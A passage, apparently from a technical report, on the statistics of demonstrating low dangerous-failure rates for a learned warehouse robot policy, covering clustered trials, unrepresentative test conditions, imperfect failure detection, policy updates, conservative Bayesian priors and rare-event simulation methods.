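| Sessions | Episodes in each | Effective trials at ρ = 0.1 | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 50 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 250 | 39 | 7.8% |

Lengthening sessions soon stops helping. If trials within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the session is worth no more than ten independent trials, however long it runs. Even a tiny correlation matters in long sessions. The excess spread over those eleven simulated rounds corresponds to a correlation within rounds of only about 0.005, yet it makes the 324 episodes in a round worth roughly 125 independent ones.

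Clustering is hard to measure in a small sample, as a hardware study by Telrandhe and Sharma shows. They compared two rules for when a robot arm should ask for help, over five sessions with 51 minutes of robot time and 79 valid attempts. Under one rule, which was used in two sessions, people intervened six times, five of them in the same session. A split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time even if each intervention were equally likely to fall in either session, so it is weak evidence of clustering. They also found no streaks of failures, since the placement after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, against 28 out of 47 overall. They still call their confidence intervals optimistic, because they calculated them as if attempts were independent.

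A zero-failure test cannot supply the correlation at all, since every session looks the same when nothing fails. The tester has to take it from more frequent events, such as failed tasks or close passes, and assume that dangerous failures cluster no more than those do. Long runs of success can cluster too, so unreliable software may pass a failure-free test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out. (Bayesian methods can include an assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation.)

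A cautious tester can avoid the correlation between trials in a session by counting each session as one trial. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) comes close to this. It reports 420 real-robot trials of five policies, grouped into 28 blocks with one instruction and one layout each, and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole blocks. If a policy had no failures, resampling would return zero every time and the interval would have no width. But 28 independent blocks without a failure would still bound the probability of a failure in a block at 10%, and the average failure rate per episode can be no higher than that. Treating the policy's 84 trials as independent would give a bound of 3.5%.

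For the warehouse robot, how much clustering adds to the required test hours depends partly on what happens after a dangerous failure. If each failure came with 4.9 others in the same shift, the 3.0 million hours would become 17.7 million. An operator who notices the first failure and stops the robot prevents the rest, so most of the extra hours are no longer needed. They are still needed if failures go unnoticed, for instance when the arm keeps passing close behind people who never turn round. A hundred robots in one building also share its lighting, floor and staff, so the tester would do better to spread them over many buildings.

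### Test conditions and the operating profile

Telrandhe and Sharma's placing policy succeeded in all ten trials in which a person set the starting position, so the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 26%. The same policy failed 19 times out of 47 (40%) in the closed loop, after the authors had added a return to the home position. These task failures endangered nobody, but a bound on dangerous failures can be wrong in the same way. The guarantee in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), as formally stated, applies only to the distribution of environments from which the tester independently drew the trials.

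Inputs in the trials must have the same distribution as those in operation, not just a similar one. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier leaves this mode out of its logs because it isn't part of normal operation. In a new application, the combination occasionally occurs, and each time the software stops doing its job. The old failure rate is therefore wrong for the new application, even though the inputs differ only in that one combination.

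A mismatch in proportions is less serious than a missing condition. If no condition is more than k times as common in service as in the test, the failure probability in service is at most k times the probability in the test, and the bound becomes 3.0k/n. If a condition never occurs in the test, k is infinite and this formula gives no useful bound. If forklifts cross the robot's path in 1% of test episodes and 5% of real ones, k is at least 5, and the test may have to be five times as long to give the same bound.

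Let q be the share of real episodes that lie outside the tested conditions. The overall probability of a dangerous failure is

p = (1 − q) × p_tested + q × p_untested.

After n failure-free episodes, p_tested is at most about 3.0/n. The test gives no information about p_untested, which could be as high as 1. The guaranteed bound is therefore

(1 − q) × 3.0/n + q,

which never falls below q, however long the test runs.

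With q = 10⁻⁴, one episode in 10,000 is outside the tested conditions, and the bound stays above 10⁻⁴ per episode, or 6 × 10⁻³ per hour at 60 episodes an hour. This is 6,000 times the warehouse robot's target and would allow about one dangerous failure a week. To meet the target without further assumptions, the share of untested episodes would have to be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

An assessor will want to assume that only some untested episodes end in danger, since nobody expects all of them to. If people are within reach of the arm in only three of every sixty untested episodes, as in the tested ones, the floor drops to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is still 300 times the target. To meet the target, at most one untested episode in 6,000 may be dangerous, and even that leaves no allowance for danger in the tested episodes. Demonstrating that rate would take 18,000 failure-free episodes, or 300 hours,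 if the tester could stage the missing conditions in their true proportions. But it is difficult to know what those conditions are, and estimating q is a separate problem.

Even experts overlook conditions that matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. If a warehouse robot had a similar dependence that no one knew about, the test log wouldn't record it.

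Good practice in comparing policies can make a test less representative. Yakefu and colleagues overlay a reference image on the live camera picture so that testers put objects back in the same places. This made results more repeatable, but it limits the test to the layouts in the reference images. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* excluded five blocks before scoring because the team could not reproduce their layouts reliably. That is sensible for ranking policies, but in a safety test, layouts that are hard to reproduce still belong to the operating profile. A safety tester would do better to draw conditions at random from warehouse records and log them, so that an assessor can later check the proportions. The operators for *ArmnetBench v0.1* varied object positions but did not record them, so an assessor cannot make that check.

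### Detection of dangerous failures

A count of zero dangerous failures may mean that none happened or that nobody noticed them. A force sensor in the robot's arm registers a blow, but not a swing that misses a worker's head by two centimetres. If the tester counts such near-contacts as dangerous, a log from force sensors alone would omit them.

If the detector catches a share d of dangerous failures, and catches each one independently, the 95% test takes

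T = 3.0 ÷ (dλ)

hours. At 90% detection, the warehouse test grows from 3.0 to 3.3 million hours, and at 50% to 6.0 million. Imperfect detection is thus affordable if the tester knows roughly how imperfect it is. Staging known dangerous events with a dummy is one way to find out. If the detector catches 29 out of 29, it catches at least 90% of such events, with 95% confidence.

The detector may miss failures for the same reason the policy causes them. If both rely on the same camera, a pallet that hides a worker from the policy also hides the worker from the detector. Testing the detector on staged events in good light would then overstate d, the share of failures it catches, for failures of this kind. If the detector can never catch some kind of failure, a count of zero gives no bound on how often it happens. Separate sensors and some human review of recordings reduce this risk.

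Automatic scoring also goes wrong in more ordinary ways. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their camera-based success detector three times, because perspective made a cube inside the tray seem to lie outside it, a cube in mid-air could seem to be in the tray, and the arm hid the tray at the moment of release.

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) validated their scoring more thoroughly than most. Their monitor checks simulated episodes against formal safety rules, such as keeping a stable grasp on an object until releasing it. They ran it on recordings of people operating the robot. A human reviewer examined all 81 violations it flagged and 19 cases it passed, and agreed with all 100 verdicts.

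The 81 confirmed violations show that the monitor raised no false alarms on those recordings. But a monitor can also report zero violations because it missed some, and only the other 19 cases, which it passed, test for that. Even if the team chose those cases at random, 19 correct verdicts are consistent with up to 14.6% of passed cases being violations, at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues call this part of the audit a small spot-check. The recordings also came from human operators, and learned policies may fail in ways that people do not.

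The same team varied the monitor's seven numerical thresholds one at a time, and only one, the tolerance for forbidden contact, affected the verdicts. The monitor agreed completely with the reviewer up to the chosen setting of 20 control steps, or one second, but agreement fell to 75% at 40 steps. A moving arm can injure someone in much less than a second, so a monitor for dangerous failures would need a stricter setting and would probably raise more false alarms. It would also have to work from real sensors, whereas the simulated monitor reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator. Huang and colleagues say that anyone who uses it on hardware must measure how much sensor errors degrade it.

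Human intervention can also hide failures. If a supervisor presses the stop button whenever the arm comes close to someone, and the tester leaves those episodes out, the count of dangerous failures can stay at zero for any policy. The cautious choice is to count those episodes as dangerous failures unless a replay shows that the arm would have stopped by itself, because understating the failure rate is worse in a safety test than overstating it. Counting every intervention as a failure did overstate the rate in the training data for *Mulligan* (2026), where operators stepped in before the robot made a mistake it could not recover from, and some of those episodes would have succeeded without help.

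Rules for discarding trials need the same care. *AutoEval* (2025), the automated test station paper, leaves trials that had to be repeated after motor failures out of its throughput figure. Telrandhe and Sharma discarded two attempts shorter than two seconds, since no policy can finish the task that fast. In both attempts, a person was still moving the cube by hand when the episode began. Leaving them out makes sense for a success rate, and Telrandhe and Sharma report that including them changes none of their conclusions. But a safety test should record any case where the arm starts to move while someone's hand is in its workspace.

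### A system that stays the same

Retraining changes the policy's response to almost every input, at least slightly, so a record from before the change describes a different policy. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, therefore treat newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release. A better average success rate isn't enough to validate them. Huang and colleagues tested three released versions of one model, each trained differently, and found about the same overall rate of safety violations per opportunity. But the versions trained on demonstrations of the target tasks broke rules about reaching into enclosures, while the version trained without those demonstrations never broke them.

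Changing a policy's instructions can change its behavior even when its weights stay the same. Huang and colleagues added a short request for caution to one policy's instructions, and its success rate fell from 43.9% to 26.4%. A longer list of safety rules reduced it to 6.9%. Violations also became somewhat rarer. A policy this sensitive to the wording of its instructions has no single failure rate that holds for every prompt format.

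A new gripper can extend the arm's reach, increase its stopping distance and alter what a wrist camera sees, so earlier trials may no longer count. The same is true of repairs. Telrandhe and Sharma had to re-seat the arm's wrist link after two of their five sessions. Success rates were somewhat lower afterwards under both rules, but there were too few attempts to tell whether the repair was responsible. Moving the robot to a new site changes the operating profile but not the machine, so the old hours count only to the extent that the old conditions cover the new ones.

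Frequent updates make a long demonstration very difficult. Suppose a hundred robots run continuously and receive a new policy every three months. Each version collects about 219,000 hours, and if no dangerous failure occurs, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 14 times the target. Fourteen versions together reach 3.0 million hours, but the total bounds only their average failure rate, so the latest version's rate could still be 14 times the target. Finishing the demonstration within one version's three months would require about 1,400 robots.

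An assessor therefore needs a definition of "the same system" before the test begins. For a learned policy, it would have to fix more than the weights:

- the processing of sensor data, the prompt format and the settings for random sampling;
- the computer and its numerical precision, and the rate at which the policy issues commands;
- the sensors, the gripper, the speed limits and any protective functions;
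- the range of sites, tasks and loads.

Wear and repair are unavoidable, so the definition also needs tolerances, such as how far a camera may shift before the hours stop counting. Hours already recorded could still count after a like-for-like repair within those tolerances.

Some software changes could pass a replay test, in which the developer feeds recorded sensor data through the old and new software with the same random draws and compares the commands. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* shows that such comparisons can work, at least in simulation. Once the team had fixed the policy's random draws, three repeats of 100 episodes gave the same outcome in every episode. If every command and its timing match, the robot would have behaved identically in the recorded test, and an assessor could reasonably count those hours toward the new version. A new logging tool might pass,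 but a retrained network would almost certainly fail. The developer would then have to restart the count or argue from other evidence that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

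## Combining trials with prior evidence

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that some software needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cited limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² for a processor in urban trains. The aircraft limit is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. But demonstrating it by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion and extended it to fault-tolerant software, which relies on several separately written versions of a program.

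Both papers also rejected the popular shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and using the trend to predict the future failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

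*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, although the standard's guidance describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. The warehouse robot's target is a thousand times less strict than the aircraft limit, but demonstrating it would still take 3.0 million hours of testing, more than most manufacturers can manage. They would like what they know about the robot before the test to count as evidence too.

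### What a failure-free record predicts

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine prior evidence with test results. The assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results to give a posterior, the updated distribution over those rates.

The simplest prior is uniform: every failure probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. A system with failure probability p survives another n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the overall chance that it does so is

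∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)²ⁿ dp = (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1).

For n = 100 this is 50.2%, and it approaches 50% as n grows. After a failure-free run, the chance of another equally long one is therefore only about even. The chance of no failures in m further demands is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 3.0 million failure-free hours, the warehouse robot would have a 75% chance of completing another million without a dangerous failure.

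A uniform prior on the failure rate is far too pessimistic for most robots, because it implies that half of all policies fail in more than half of their episodes. But choosing a more favourable prior is risky, because if a test produces no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior's shape at very low failure rates, and nobody can defend that shape in detail.

### The least favourable prior

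In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that is least favourable to the claim. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the robot's dangerous-failure rate is at most ε, an engineering goal well below the target b, and states no other beliefs about the rate.

The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ at exactly ε. Of all the rates up to ε, this one is least likely to produce a failure-free test, so the test supports it least. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes just above b, where the robot misses its target but has the best chance of getting through the test anyway. After T failure-free hours, the posterior probability c that the robot meets its target is

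c = θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)].

Solving for T gives the length of the test:

T = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (b − ε).

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version that also covers tests with failures. The paper applies it to self-driving cars, with a target of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile and an engineering goal a hundred times lower. It reports that 95% posterior confidence requires 69 million miles if θ = 0.9 and 476 million if θ = 0.1. The formula above gives the same figures. The classical bound requires 275 million miles, so a prior belief as weak as θ = 0.1 makes the test longer.

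For the warehouse robot, let the engineering goal be 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a tenth of the target. The formula then gives these test lengths:

| Prior probability θ that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours, 95% posterior | Failure-free hours, 99% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 million | 7.5 million |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million | 5.1 million |
| 0.9 | 0.83 million | 2.7 million |
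| 0.95 | none | 1.8 million |

The test is shorter than the classical 3.0 million hours only if θ is above about 0.56. At θ = 0.9, a hundred robots running continuously could finish it in just under a year. At θ = 0.95, the assessor needs no test because they were already 95% confident.

A shorter test is also weaker. A robot with a dangerous-failure rate just above the target would complete 0.83 million hours without a dangerous failure 44% of the time, compared with 5% for the classical test. Most of the assessor's confidence therefore comes from the prior of 0.9. If the prior should have been 0.5, passing this test justifies only 68% confidence.

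After a single dangerous failure, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ on the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect robot would hardly ever have failed. The assessor therefore has to state a lower limit on the rate as well. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can fail however good the software is. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the warehouse robot and θ = 0.9, one failure raises the required total from 0.83 million to 7.7 million hours. A classical test that allows one failure takes 4.7 million hours.

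The least favourable prior also depends on the claim, so an assessor who reuses a prior that was cautious for a different claim may get an answer that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive it for the probability that software will run without failure for some further period. Suppose the warehouse robot has completed the 0.83 million hours and the assessor asks about the next million. The least favourable prior then places the doubtful 10% at about 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly below the target, and the robot has at least an 88% chance of completing those hours without a dangerous failure. A uniform prior gives 45%.

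### Whether a neural network can earn a prior of 0.9

Zhao and colleagues would start with the share of similar, similarly verified systems that later turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor lowers that share to allow for doubts about the records, and raises it if the new system runs in simulation without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) also lists independent tests, robustness analyses and the quality of the development process as possible evidence. Formal procedures can turn expert judgement on such evidence into probabilities, and nuclear risk assessors have used them where data were scarce.

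One objection to relying on such a history is the number of hours it would need. Showing with 95% confidence that one earlier policy had a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million failure-free hours. To conclude from history alone, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of comparable policies are that good, an assessor would need 29 such policies and none that exceeded that rate. That comes to 870 million hours, to save about two million hours of testing. An assessor could accept weaker evidence on each policy, but then the 0.9 would rest largely on judgement.

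Littlewood and Strigini give two further reasons for doubt, both about conventional software. Developers often use software to build radically new systems, for which earlier successes are a poor guide. Software can also respond very differently to nearly identical inputs, so good behaviour in one case is weak evidence of good behaviour in the next. Both reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a machine-learning system correct. Expert elicitation makes the experts' reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't remove these doubts or show that 90% is the right number.

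The strongest argument for 0.9 concerns safety subsystems rather than the learned policy. Zhao and colleagues point to simple subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings a vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, and similar ones have long service records. For a robot with such a stop, 0.9 may be defensible, provided the stop acts in the situations where the policy endangers people. For a learned policy with nothing to stop the arm, 0.9 isn't defensible on the evidence described here. An assessor who accepts 0.5 instead again needs 3.3 million hours.

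### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far also assume independent trials. Rather than assume this outright, the assessor can state how probable it is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model by the statistician Klotz for this purpose. It has two unknowns: x, the overall probability that a trial fails, and r, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If r = x, trials are independent. If r is larger, failures cluster. The probability of a failure after a success is

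(1 − r)x ÷ (1 − x),

and n successes in a row have probability

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When r = 1, the second factor is always 1, so a system that succeeds on its first trial succeeds on every later one, however large x is. With r = 1, a system would therefore pass a test of any length with probability 1 − x, so the test could not distinguish it from a good one.

The assessor assigns one probability to positive correlation and another to negative correlation, each 5% in the paper's examples. As failure-free trials accumulate, posterior confidence at first rises almost as it would with independent trials, then peaks and eventually falls to zero. The possibility of negative correlation has almost no effect, because evenly spread failures would have appeared in a long test.

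The same calculation can be done for the warehouse robot using the least favourable prior from Salako and Zhao's later work. With θ = 0.9 and a 1% probability of positive correlation, reaching 95% posterior confidence takes 1.0 million failure-free hours instead of 0.83 million. If that probability is 5%, confidence peaks at about 93% after 2.2 million failure-free hours, then falls to 47% after 30 million.

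This surprising drop occurs because the assessor did not rule out a faulty test. A robot with a rate of 10⁻⁷ has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, whereas a robot with r = 1 is almost certain to do so. A longer failure-free record is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the test, such as scenes that were all easy or a detector that misses failures.

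Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence does little harm in some cases, such as when software is simple enough that it may contain no faults. In an example with 10⁵ failure-free tests, the 99% bound on the failure probability for such software is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are independent, and rises only gradually as doubt about independence increases. If the best the assessor can hope for is instead a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the bound under independence is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, but a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated raises it to 0.1. Salako and Zhao say that driving software based on machine learning can't be expected to be free of faults, and the same surely holds for a robot policy.

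A few failures can also help, since they rule out r = 1. If the system then runs long enough without another failure, confidence can approach certainty, although this takes considerable extra testing. This does not work if the assessor's initial doubts were too strong. For example, after isolated failures, confidence stays at zero however long testing continues if the assessor initially considered positive correlation at least as probable as θ.

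For a robot, the more practical remedy is to set an upper limit on r. A policy can't plausibly fail in every episode for years once it has failed in one, especially if the tester resets the scene. In Klotz's model, failures come in runs that average 1/(1 − r) trials, and new runs begin at a rate of about (1 − r)x. Failure-free hours therefore keep raising confidence as long as (1 − r)b is greater than ε. For the warehouse robot, with ε at a tenth of b, an average run must contain fewer than ten failures. As with the correlation within sessions, the evidence for such a limit would have to come from more frequent events, such as failed tasks.

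### Missing detail in failure records

Many service logs record that a failure happened but not what kind it was. The 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad examines how this omission affects a safety claim. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can intervene needlessly, with probability P, or fail to intervene when it should, with probability Q. The assessor wants a bound on P + Q and starts 90% confident that the sum is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

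Four theorems cover the combinations of two kinds of record and two kinds of prior belief. The record gives either the type of each failure or only the total number of failures. The assessor sets either one lower limit for P + Q or separate lower limits for P and Q. If no failures have occurred, all four theorems give the same result because there is nothing to classify.

After one failure they differ enormously. Suppose the record shows a missed intervention and the assessor has set a lower limit only for the sum. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor never misses an intervention, and its few errors are all needless interventions. The failure therefore proves that the monitor is bad, and no amount of further testing restores any confidence. With a separate limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, recovery is possible but can still be very slow. If the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ successful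 classifications, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more to return to 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as when the record shows only the total.

So an assessor who knows less about the failure gets a more optimistic answer, even with a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

The thousandfold difference depends on how ambitious the claim is. After 9 × 10¹¹ successes, the bound is less than 1% above the engineering goal, and even many more successes barely distinguish two rates that close. The warehouse robot's target, by contrast, is ten times its goal. Suppose the robot has two types of dangerous failure, hitting someone with the arm and dropping a load on them, each with a lower limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. After one failure of known type, 95% confidence takes 9.3 million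 hours in total, compared with 7.7 million if the record doesn't give the type. But the lower limits are hard to justify, and they get harder to justify as an assessor divides failures into more types, because less is known about how rare each type could be.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a system that changes during the assessment. Version A has run for T_A hours without a failure, and version B replaces it. The assessor keeps the belief θ about version A and adds a belief, held with probability φ, that version B's failure rate is no higher than version A's.

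The least favourable prior now has three parts. With probability φ + θ − 1, both versions have the rate ε. With probability 1 − θ, both are just above the target. With probability 1 − φ, version A is nearly perfect and version B is just above the target. If version B runs for T_B hours without a failure, the weights of these parts become approximately

- (φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(T_A + T_B)),
- (1 − θ) × e^(−b(T_A + T_B)),
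- (1 − φ) × e^(−bT_B).

The posterior confidence in version B is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. Version A's hours don't reduce the third weight, because a nearly perfect version A would have run them without a failure. If φ is 1 − θ or less, the least favourable prior leaves no confidence in version B, however long it runs.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which version A has completed the 69 million miles that θ = 0.9 requires. If φ = 1, version B needs no further miles. If φ = 0.99, it needs 19 million, and if φ = 0.8, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what version A needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief about how good the system is. The same model also applies to an unchanged vehicle that moves to a new city, or a robot that moves to a new warehouse.

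If the warehouse robot's version A has completed its 0.83 million hours, the formula gives:

| Probability φ that version B is no worse | Further failure-free hours for version B |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.24 million |
| 0.95 | 0.91 million |
| 0.9 | 1.5 million |
| 0.8 | 2.2 million |

A hundred robots with a new policy every three months collect about 0.22 million hours per version, which is almost as many as each version would need if φ = 0.99. But doubt accumulates over successive updates. If each of ten updates has a 1% chance of making the policy worse, the assessor can be sure only that φ is at least 0.9 for the tenth version compared with the original. A longer record for version A helps up to a point. After about 1.2 million hours, a version B with φ = 0.99 needs no test of its own. Beyond about 15 million hours it needs one again, because such a long record makes it more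 likely that version A was nearly perfect and version B is not.

A value of φ = 0.99 seems hard to justify for a retrained network. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to conventional software can introduce a new fault, and that the possible increase in the failure rate has no upper limit. Retraining changes far more than a typical repair does. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it, which takes the hours that the manufacturer hoped to save.

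If retraining has made the policy worse, the shortened test will often miss it. A version B with twice the permitted failure rate would complete the 0.24 million hours without a dangerous failure 62% of the time. Even at ten times the permitted rate, it would do so 9% of the time. Version A's record does not reduce this risk, because it counts towards version B only if the belief about the change was right.

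## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can supply test hours much faster than a warehouse can. A developer running 1,000 copies of a simulator, each at ten times real time, would complete 10,000 hours of operation every hour and finish the 3.0 million hours of the zero-failure test in twelve and a half days. However, the measured failure rate may not hold for the real robot, and measuring rare failures takes a lot of computation even in simulation.

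### The cost of plain simulation

In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws the conditions of each run at the frequencies of the operating profile and counts the failures. If each of N independent runs fails with probability P, the relative standard error of the estimate (its standard error as a share of P) is

√((1 − P) ÷ (N × P)).

When the failure probability per run, P, is small, the relative error of its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs if P is 10⁻⁶.

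At the warehouse robot's limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per episode, observing 100 failures takes six billion episodes, or nearly 14 months on the simulators above. The tester can save time by simulating only the three episodes in sixty that bring someone within reach of the arm. The limit for these encounters is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures each, so observing 100 failures takes 300 million encounters, or about three weeks. A zero-failure test needs only a thirty-third as many runs, but a policy whose failure rate is just below the limit nearly always fails it. A simulator that renders camera images may run far slower than assumed here. Every retrained policy also needs new runs.

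Importance sampling and subset simulation are two families of methods designed to reach the same precision with thousands of runs instead of millions. The examples below use a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter, a round number about three times the robot's limit.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let x stand for all the conditions of a run. The nominal distribution p(x) describes how often those conditions occur in use, and the proposal q(x) describes how often the tester simulates them. Each run gets a weight

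w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x),

and the estimate of the failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

If forklifts cross the robot's path in 1% of real encounters and 50% of simulated ones, each simulated run with a forklift has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 10 of 10,000 simulated runs fail, and all 10 failures involve forklifts, the estimated real failure rate is 10 × 0.02/10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

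The estimate is right on average because multiplying by p/q cancels the oversampling, provided that q is above zero wherever failures can occur. Its variance is

(1/N) × [∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx − P²],

with the integral taken over the failure region. This is small if the proposal is large wherever failures are likely under the nominal distribution. The ideal proposal produces only failures, in their true proportions. Every run then has a weight of exactly P, and the variance is zero. But as Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, point out, constructing this proposal requires knowing P already.

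A toy example shows how many runs a good but imperfect proposal can save. Suppose that whether the arm hits a passing worker depends only on how far the worker drifts from the middle of the aisle towards the robot. This distance, measured in standard deviations, follows a standard normal distribution, and contact occurs beyond 4.75, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the tester centres the proposal at 4.75 instead of 0, the arm hits half of the simulated workers, and each hit has a weight of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating the probability of contact with a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

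A bad proposal can give a worse estimate than sampling without one. If the tester also halves the proposal's standard deviation, to concentrate the runs around 4.75, the estimate's variance becomes infinite. This happens because workers who drift much further than 4.75 appear too rarely in the simulation and have enormous weights when they do appear.

### Adapting the proposal with the cross-entropy method

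A tester rarely knows where the failures are, so the proposal has to be learned. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. It needs a graded score for each run, such as the smallest distance between the arm and the person, with zero meaning contact. A round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of conditions from the current proposal, which at the start is the nominal distribution, and simulate them.
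2. Keep the runs that came closest to failure, usually the best 10 or 20%.
3. Weight these runs by p/q and fit a new proposal to them by maximum likelihood.
4. Stop adapting once enough runs in a batch fail, and estimate P from a batch drawn from the latest proposal.

The third step makes the proposal distribution as close to the ideal one as its mathematical form allows. It measures the difference between them with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to cross-entropy.

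If the method in the toy example keeps the best 10% of runs and moves only the proposal's centre, the centre moves on average from 0 to 1.75, then to 3.32 and 4.80. In the fourth round, about half the runs end in contact. With 1,000 runs per round, the estimate has a relative error of about 7% after 4,000 runs.

Papaioannou and colleagues published an improved version in 2019 that uses every run, giving more weight to those closer to failure, instead of discarding most of each batch. Gao and Karniadakis extend this method by adding a heavy-tailed component to the proposal, which explores extreme conditions in the early rounds, and by automatically removing redundant components. They tested it on a heat-conduction problem with ten random variables and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. About three rounds of 1,000 runs gave an estimate within 1% of the reference value on average, and the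 estimates varied by only 3.5% across 50 repeats. Plain simulation would have needed about 1.7 billion runs for that precision. However, the test problem had a smooth temperature field and did not involve a robot.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. Let F₁ contain the 10% of runs that come closest to failure, F₂ the closest 10% of those, and so on until the last set contains only failures. Then

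P = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅),

and six factors of 0.1 make 10⁻⁶. In the toy example, the levels are drifts of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations. The split that Thumm and colleagues made, into prediction faults and contacts after a fault, follows the same principle with two factors.

The hard part is producing runs that already lie in F₁ or F₅. The tester starts from runs that reached the current level, changes their conditions slightly and simulates again. If the changed run still reaches the level, it becomes the starting point for the next change. Otherwise, the tester keeps the old one. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, with a rule that keeps the nominal proportions correct. With 1,000 runs at each level, the total is 6,000.

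If all runs were independent, each level would contribute a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, and the six levels together would give a relative error of √0.054, or 23%. Plain simulation would need 18.5 million runs for the same precision. But the runs in a chain resemble one another, so the error is at least 23%. If they carry only a third as much information as independent runs, it is 40%.

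The number of runs needed grows with the number of zeros in P, not with 1/P. If P is at the warehouse robot's per-episode limit, eight levels would be enough, and an estimate from 8,000 runs would have an error of at least 26%.

Subset simulation depends on the graded score even more than the cross-entropy method does, because it has to reach failures by way of near misses. This works if the arm hits people when they walk a little closer than usual. If the policy instead keeps a safe distance from everyone it recognises but drives the arm straight into a worker it mistakes for a sack, the method works badly, because the distances in the other runs don't help to locate that failure.

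### What the tester samples for a robot policy

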